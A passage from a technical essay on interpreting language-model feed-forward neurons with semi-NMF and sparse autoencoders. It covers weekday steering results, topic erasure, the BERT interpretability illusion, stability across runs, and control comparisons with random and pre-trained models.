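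The day components merge because their neurons overlap. All seven share a core set, and each also has neurons that are in none of the other six. The Saturday and Sunday components share more neurons with each other than with the weekday components.

To see what these sets do, the team amplified them in GPT-2 Large while the model read "I think that", and recorded how the logits of the seven day names changed. Each column in the table is a set of amplified neurons and each row a day name:

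| Day name | Shared core | Mon only | Tue only | Wed only | Thu only | Fri only | Sat only | Sun only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | 5.8 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| "Tuesday" | 5.7 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| "Wednesday" | 5.4 | −1.0 | −2.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| "Thursday" | 5.8 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | 4.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
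| "Friday" | 6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| "Saturday" | 5.4 | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| "Sunday" | 4.7 | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

The shared neurons raise the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. A rise of 5 makes a token about 150 times as likely relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. Each day's exclusive neurons raise the logit of that day's name, and they lower the others in 40 of 42 cases. In the two exceptions, Thursday's neurons also raise "Wednesday" a little, and Saturday's raise "Sunday".

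A group of neurons can favour a day mostly by suppressing the others. Tuesday's neurons add only 0.5 to "Tuesday" but subtract at least 2.2 from every other day. If the effects add up, amplifying the core and Tuesday's neurons together would raise "Tuesday" by 5.7 + 0.5 = 6.2 and its closest rival, "Friday", by 6.0 − 2.4 = 3.6. The team did not test this combination, and the effects may not add up exactly after passing through the layers above.

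The table provides a control for the exclusive neurons, because a push that merely disturbed the model would be unlikely to favour the right day in all seven cases. It provides no such control for the core, because it lists only day names. The core neurons may also raise the logits of "January", "tomorrow" or capitalised nouns in general, in which case "weekday" would be too narrow a name. The changes in logits also don't show what the model would write, because few sentences continue "I think that" with a day, and a very unlikely word can become 150 times as likely and still be rare.

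### Broad and narrow components

To test whether the pattern extends beyond weekdays, the team built 873 sentences around 50 everyday nouns and their parts or members, such as a car and its tyres. The team factorised the activations into 500 components, then factorised the resulting neuron weights into 200 broader ones. A narrow component counted as a child of a broad one if it supplied at least 2.5% of the broad component's weight. For every parent with two or more children, the team steered with each component separately and listed the tokens whose logits rose most.

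In Llama 3.1, 46% of the tokens in the children's top-10 lists also appeared in the parent's top 50, compared with 5% for randomly paired components. In Gemma 2, the figures were 37% and 0%. The children's lists hardly overlapped with one another, so a parent seems to combine several different effects.

The team concludes that the hierarchy belongs to the network and is no artefact of the method. That goes further than the evidence, because the second factorisation builds each narrow component out of broad ones:

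$$H_k \approx \sum_p W'_{kp}\, H'_p \quad\Rightarrow\quad o_k \approx \sum_p W'_{kp}\, o'_p$$

H′ holds the neuron weights of the broad components, o′ₚ is the output vector of broad component p, and the weights W′ are non-negative. A child's output vector therefore includes a positive multiple of its parent's output vector, so the two should promote some of the same tokens whatever the network has learned. Random pairs have no such link, so comparing against them can't show whether the overlap comes from what the network learned or from the factorisation itself. Running the same procedure on activations shuffled between tokens would give a better baseline.

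### Later tests

No team outside Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University appears to have repeated the steering test. The group itself has tested semi-NMF components in the opposite way, by removing them. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tried to make two chat models forget 18 topics, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. They found semi-NMF components related to each topic and removed the corresponding directions from the feed-forward weights. They then asked multiple-choice questions with four options, for which guessing gives 25%:

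| Method | Gemma 2, erased topic | Gemma 2, similar topics | Llama 3.1, erased topic | Llama 3.1, similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 73.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| Semi-NMF | 43.7% | 69.9% | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 36.9% | 76.6% |

Erasing the semi-NMF components removed about 60% of Gemma's above-chance accuracy on the erased topics and nearly 70% of Llama's, so the models were evidently using the information in these components. But accuracy on similar topics, such as other fantasy novels, also fell by 17 to 19 points, so the components were far from specific to their topics.

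CRISP, which relies on SAE features, erased more than semi-NMF and did slightly less collateral damage. When the models had to answer in their own words, CRISP again erased more but also did more harm to their answers on similar topics. Semi-NMF's lead in the steering test doesn't carry over to removal. However, CRISP also edits the model differently, by fine-tuning it to suppress the chosen features, and this difference alone could explain the gap.

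Suslik and colleagues got better results by also editing the model's input token embeddings. With this addition, the semi-NMF method cut Llama's accuracy on the erased topics to 29.1%, and further training on texts about a topic restored only about 6 points. CRISP with the same addition ended at 52% accuracy after such training. Some information about a topic is evidently stored outside the feed-forward layers, so factorising their activations cannot capture all of it.

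The steering study used fewer than 500 components in its main tests and left open whether the method would work with thousands. The same group then took a different approach in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which divides the activation space into as many as 32,000 regions, learned from 100 million activations. It steers by moving the current vector towards the centre of a region. This beat SAE features in most settings, typically by a factor of about two. However, the method uses the running sum passed between blocks, so its regions do not correspond to groups of feed-forward neurons.

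Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether neurons need to be grouped. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that single feed-forward neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. They chose these neurons by estimating each one's effect on the output, whereas NMF groups neurons that fire together, regardless of their effect.

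Shafran and Geva also co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues, which concludes that semi-NMF matches SAEs in small evaluations. Even this modest conclusion therefore comes partly from researchers with reason to favour the method.

### From steering to a classifier's decision

The mechanics of steering carry over directly to a fine-tuned classifier, where a component in the final block shifts the difference between two label scores in proportion to oₖ · d. But steering and explaining a decision involve different multipliers. Leaving out normalisation and any extra layer in the head,

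$$\text{effect of steering} = \alpha\,(o_k \cdot d), \qquad \text{contribution to this decision} = W_{1k}\,(o_k \cdot d)$$

The analyst chooses α, while W₁ₖ is the component's weight on the marker token of the review being explained. Suppose a component for insults has oₖ · d = −3 and one for faint praise has −0.5. Steering with α = 5 moves the score difference by −15 for insults and by −2.5 for faint praise. Now suppose the review contains no insults, and W₁ₖ is 0 for the insult component and 4 for the faint-praise component. The faint-praise component then contributed −2 to the score difference, and the insult component contributed nothing to the review's negative label despite its larger steering effect.

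*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests steering and ablation separately. Its steering test starts from inputs where a feature is off and forces it on. To explain the label given to one review, an analyst needs ablation, applied to the activations that review produced.

A steering test is also easier to pass in a classifier than in a generative model. A generative model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a push that favours "Thursday" over the six other days is quite specific. With two labels, adding any output vector that is not perpendicular to d favours one label, and subtracting it favours the other. If the analyst can choose the sign and keep raising the strength, almost any group of neurons in the final block, even a random one, can push the marker towards "positive". A steering result for a classifier therefore means little unless the component moves the scores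 much further than random groups of the same size and total activation.

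## Control comparisons: other data, other runs, untrained and pre-trained models

A control shows what a result would look like if the claim behind it were false. Random neuron groups are the control for steering. Interpretations of components also need a control, because a component can be easy to name without affecting any label. To find out where an interpretable pattern comes from, the analyst can change the texts, the random initialisation of the factorisation, or the model itself.

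Nobody appears to have run these controls on NMF components from the feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned text classifier. The available evidence comes from other methods and other layers, and mostly from models that were not fine-tuned.

### One unit with several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base without fine-tuning it. The sentences came from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They studied the 768 entries of the marker token's final vector. They call these entries neurons, but they are not feed-forward neurons, so "units" is safer here.

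Unit 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each dataset. The Quora questions that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described events on particular dates. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

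| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets. The result for random directions is more damaging because it means a readable pattern is no evidence that a unit is special.

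Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in vector space. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the group of sentences furthest along a given direction differs between datasets. Some of the patterns may come from the annotators, who varied widely in how many they found.

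The team found some directions with a consistent meaning. For 915 common words, it checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-unit pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarises the study as concluding that none of the dataset patterns reflects what a unit encodes, but these counts don't support so strong a conclusion.

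*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion. Each helps to predict one particular next token, and the texts that activate it most come from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied text collection. The paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

NMF components can mislead in the same way. Suppose two neurons fire together on insults in film reviews, with activations (4, 4), and NMF puts them in a component h with neuron weights (1, 1). In news articles, the second neuron fires alone on dates, with activations (0, 8). If this is the only component, the best token weight for activations a is

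$$w = \frac{a \cdot h}{h \cdot h}$$

This gives 8/2 = 4 for the insult and also for the date. An analyst would name the component "insults" after seeing film reviews but "dates" after seeing news articles. However, the component reconstructs the insult exactly but reconstructs the date as (4, 4), which leaves half of the date's squared activation unexplained. A sharp rise in reconstruction error on new texts is therefore a warning that a component's name may not apply to them.

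To run this control on a film-review classifier, the analyst would hold the neuron weights fixed and compute token weights for product reviews, news and fiction. Readers who don't know where the tokens came from would name each component from its top tokens. They would also name fake components, made by shuffling each component's neuron weights among the neurons. If the fakes are just as easy to name, then being able to name the real components is no evidence that NMF found meaningful groups.

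The semi-NMF study's test on new sentences is only a partial substitute. Language models wrote both the original and the new sentences, so the two sets may be very similar.

If a classifier only ever receives film reviews, a component that tracks insults in those reviews can help to explain its labels even if the same neurons respond to dates in other text. The component's name then needs the qualification "in film reviews", and it may no longer be accurate if the owner starts using the classifier on product reviews.

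### How much components change between runs

The best measurements of NMF's run-to-run stability on text come from topic modelling, where the matrix holds word counts instead of activations. In *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017) factorised ten text collections with scikit-learn, using 100 random starts for each. They matched topics between every pair of runs and compared the top ten words of each matched topic. The average overlap, defined as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists, ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 depending on the collection. These scores correspond to roughly eight or nine shared words out of ten.

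Some differences between runs were larger than those averages. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, only 0.4% of pairs of runs produced the same grouping of all the articles by main topic. A topic found in one run could also be missing from the next. The runs stopped after at most 100 iterations, so some of the variation may come from unfinished optimisation.

Belford and colleagues also tried NNDSVD, which computes the initial W and H from a singular value decomposition of the table. The top words then stayed identical across runs in eight of the ten collections. But a fixed start makes runs agree whether or not the solution is good, which they call "redundant stability". Ecco's fixed random seed has the same effect.

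In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small generative model. Both SAEs had about 32,000 features and saw the same data in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. A feature counted as shared if its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both its input weights and its output weights. Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for larger SAEs, with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B.

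Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. A feature that is easy to interpret therefore won't necessarily appear in a second run.

Unshared features may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have little individual effect and respond mainly to rare surface forms. But several unstable features together may span a space that recurs in every run, which each SAE divides differently.

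One study compares NMF's relatives with SAEs directly, though on an image model. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, fitted 2,000 components to activations from DINOv2 and repeated the process with four seeds. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between matched components:

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Convex-NMF | 0.933 | 55% |
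| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67% |
| Standard SAE | 0.710 | 84% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 90% |

Convex-NMF builds its components from averages of data points, and the archetypal SAE, which the team proposed, also keeps its features close to such averages. A TopK SAE allows only a fixed number of features to be active at a time. By these figures, semi-NMF is much more stable than ordinary SAEs but reconstructs the activations less well.

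Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, showed that archetypal SAEs are stable because every run starts from the same cluster centres, which makes the features of two runs identical before training. On the DINOv2 example, the average distance between matched features (one minus their cosine similarity) was 0.433 for TopK SAEs with random starts and 0.243 for archetypal SAEs. TopK SAEs that started from the same cluster centres were the most stable, at 0.068. The order was the same on a layer of Pythia-160M.

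Brzozowski and Chung did not retest semi-NMF, so its score of 0.925 still stands. But their remedy suits NMF well. They start runs from different random values and record the distance between them throughout training. If the data determine the components, the runs should begin far apart and move closer together.

### What a high similarity score can hide

Cosine similarity flatters NMF, because neuron weights are never negative. Take two unrelated components whose weights are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Their expected similarity is roughly the average product of two weights divided by the average square of one:

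$$\cos \approx \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac13} = 0.75$$

This pair would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7 despite having nothing in common. For vectors whose entries can be positive or negative, the corresponding value is close to zero.

Brzozowski and Chung describe a related problem with activations whose average is far from zero. The cluster centres all lie in roughly the same direction from the origin, so they look alike. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average similarity between different centres in Pythia-160M from 0.362 to 0.002.

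A method can also score well on matches between runs because many of its components resemble one another. In the DINOv2 comparison, semi-NMF's components had a stable rank of 5.4, compared with 141.6 for the TopK SAE. Stable rank is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors uses substantially. When 2,000 components are concentrated in a few directions, each can easily have a close match in another run. A fair baseline is the similarity between each component and its nearest neighbour in the same run, and matches between runs should be clearly closer than that.

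Even a genuine similarity above 0.9 can conceal a difference that matters. In the earlier three-token table, matching the parts of the mixed-token factorisation, (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), with those of the pure-token one, (2,1,3) and (1,2,3), gives each pair a similarity of

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{14}} \approx 0.94$$

This score is higher than any in the DINOv2 table, but the token weights of the two factorisations are quite different. The two pairs of parts span the same plane, as in the unstable SAE features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied. Analysts read the token weights, so they should compare these between runs as well as the neuron weights.

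The semi-NMF study of feed-forward layers compared ways of starting the algorithm only by convergence speed and average scores. Runs with similar average scores may not have found the same components. A direct test for a classifier would use perhaps 20 random starts on the same clipped table, discard runs with clearly higher error, and report how many of the remaining runs contain a match with similar token weights for each named component. Repeating this with different halves of the reviews would show whether the components also depend on the sample. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) compared two halves of a collection of face photographs in this way, but used the same random seed for both, so part of the agreement it found may come from the shared start.

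### Readable features in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any interpretable component in it must come from the texts, the architecture or the reader's own interpretation. Sajjad and colleagues note in their survey that researchers who train small classifiers to detect concepts in activations already use random networks as a check.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the vectors passed between blocks in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then did the same with copies of each model whose random weights matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. A language model described 100 features from each SAE. Each description was scored by how well the language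 model could use it alone to identify the texts in which the marked tokens had activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. When the team gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated, the scores fell almost to chance. Readable features therefore seem to require a consistent input vector for each word but not training, which would explain the overlap.

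Training did make a clear difference in some settings. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier studies of a one-layer transformer and of chess-playing models also found a clear advantage for trained networks. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores cannot prove that a feature reflects learned computation, not that SAEs on trained models find nothing of value.

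A random feed-forward layer would very likely yield readable NMF components too, although nobody seems to have tried it. Every "he" in a passage enters the first layer with nearly the same vector. With random input weights, this vector activates about half of the layer's 3,072 neurons in BERT-base, and nearly the same half each time. An unrelated word activates a different half, with about 768 neurons in common by chance. NMF can therefore give "he" its own component, which could be mistaken for a pronoun component like Alammar's.

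A component that also covered "him", "she" and "they" would be harder to dismiss. In a fully random network, these words' vectors are unrelated, so there is no reason for them to share a component. If the researchers randomise the blocks but keep the trained token vectors, pronouns may share a component because their vectors are already similar. Heap and colleagues tested both kinds of random network, and an NMF study should do the same.

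They also found a measure that separated trained from random models. It records how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. For NMF, let p_{kv} be the share of component k's total token weight that falls on vocabulary item v. The spread is then the entropy

$$E_k = -\sum_v p_{kv} \log_2 p_{kv}$$

A component active on a single word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. The entropy of SAE features rose in later layers of the trained Pythia models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. For a classifier, an analyst could randomise the blocks, rerun the factorisation on the same reviews at the same rank, and compare the entropies and the names readers give the components.

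A component that also appears in a random network can still be relevant to the label. For example, a sentiment classifier may well rely on the word "dull", which a random network can also distinguish. The match would show only that training was not necessary to produce the pattern. Interventions are needed to test whether the classifier uses it.

### The model before fine-tuning

A classifier's own pre-trained model is the closest comparison available. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, so neuron 856 of layer 2 in one model corresponds to neuron 856 of layer 2 in the other. The analyst can run the same reviews through both models and compare the components without first matching up the neurons.

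Many readable components probably exist before fine-tuning. To predict the hidden word in "She ___ the film last night", BERT has to detect that a past-tense verb fits, so neurons that help with this are useful in pre-training, before the model is trained on any sentiment labels.

Fine-tuning may then leave their firing patterns alone. Let z be the difference between the two label scores, p the predicted probability of "positive", and y the correct label (1 for positive, 0 for negative). The gradient of the training loss L with respect to the activation of neuron j on token t is

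$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{tj}} = (p - y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_{tj}}$$

If a neuron's activation has no effect on the score difference, the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation is zero, so the activation does not contribute to updates of the weights that determine when the neuron fires. In the final block of a classifier that reads only the marker token, this gradient is zero on every other token. Activations on ordinary words can still change there, but only as a side effect of other updates. A syntactic component on ordinary words in that layer is therefore especially likely to be left over from pre-training.

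The same reasoning applies to *TASTY*'s components for access modifiers and for-loops, since CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were pre-trained on large amounts of code. Running the same programs through the pre-trained models would require little more than loading different weights.

An unchanged component is not necessarily an unused one, however. The gradient for a neuron's output vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_t a_{tj}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \mathrm{FFN}(x_t)}$$

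which can be large even when the neuron's activations have no effect on the label yet. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on "never" both before and after fine-tuning. If training turns its output vector so that each unit of activation shifts the score difference by −1.5 instead of 0, the neuron now contributes −3. NMF would find the same component in both models, because it looks only at activations. A before-and-after study therefore needs to compare the components' output vectors as well, and to remove shared components from the classifier to see whether the label changes.

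How far fine-tuning moves the feed-forward activations has to be measured for each classifier, since it depends on the task and the training settings. Comparing models in this way has become a research topic of its own, which Barez and colleagues cover under the name *model diffing*. One way to do it with NMF is to place the activations of both models side by side, with the same tokens as rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} A_{\text{pre}} & A_{\text{fine}} \end{pmatrix} \approx W \begin{pmatrix} H_{\text{pre}} & H_{\text{fine}} \end{pmatrix}$$

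Each component then has one set of token weights and two sets of neuron weights. For example, with two neurons in each model, a past-tense component might have neuron weights of (2, 0) both before and after fine-tuning, while a component for dismissive adjectives might have (0, 0) before and (0, 3) after. Crosscoders, sparse autoencoders trained on several layers or models at once, use a similar idea.

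The analyst should scale the two tables to the same overall magnitude, or the model with larger activations will dominate the squared error. The analyst also needs to know how much components vary between random starts on a single model, because a difference between the two models means little unless it exceeds that variation.

A component that appears only after fine-tuning could still result from more training on film reviews, whatever their labels. To check this, the analyst can fine-tune a second copy of the pre-trained model on the same reviews with their labels shuffled. If, across several training runs of each kind, the component for dismissive adjectives forms with the true labels but not with the shuffled ones, it depends on the link between the reviews and their labels.
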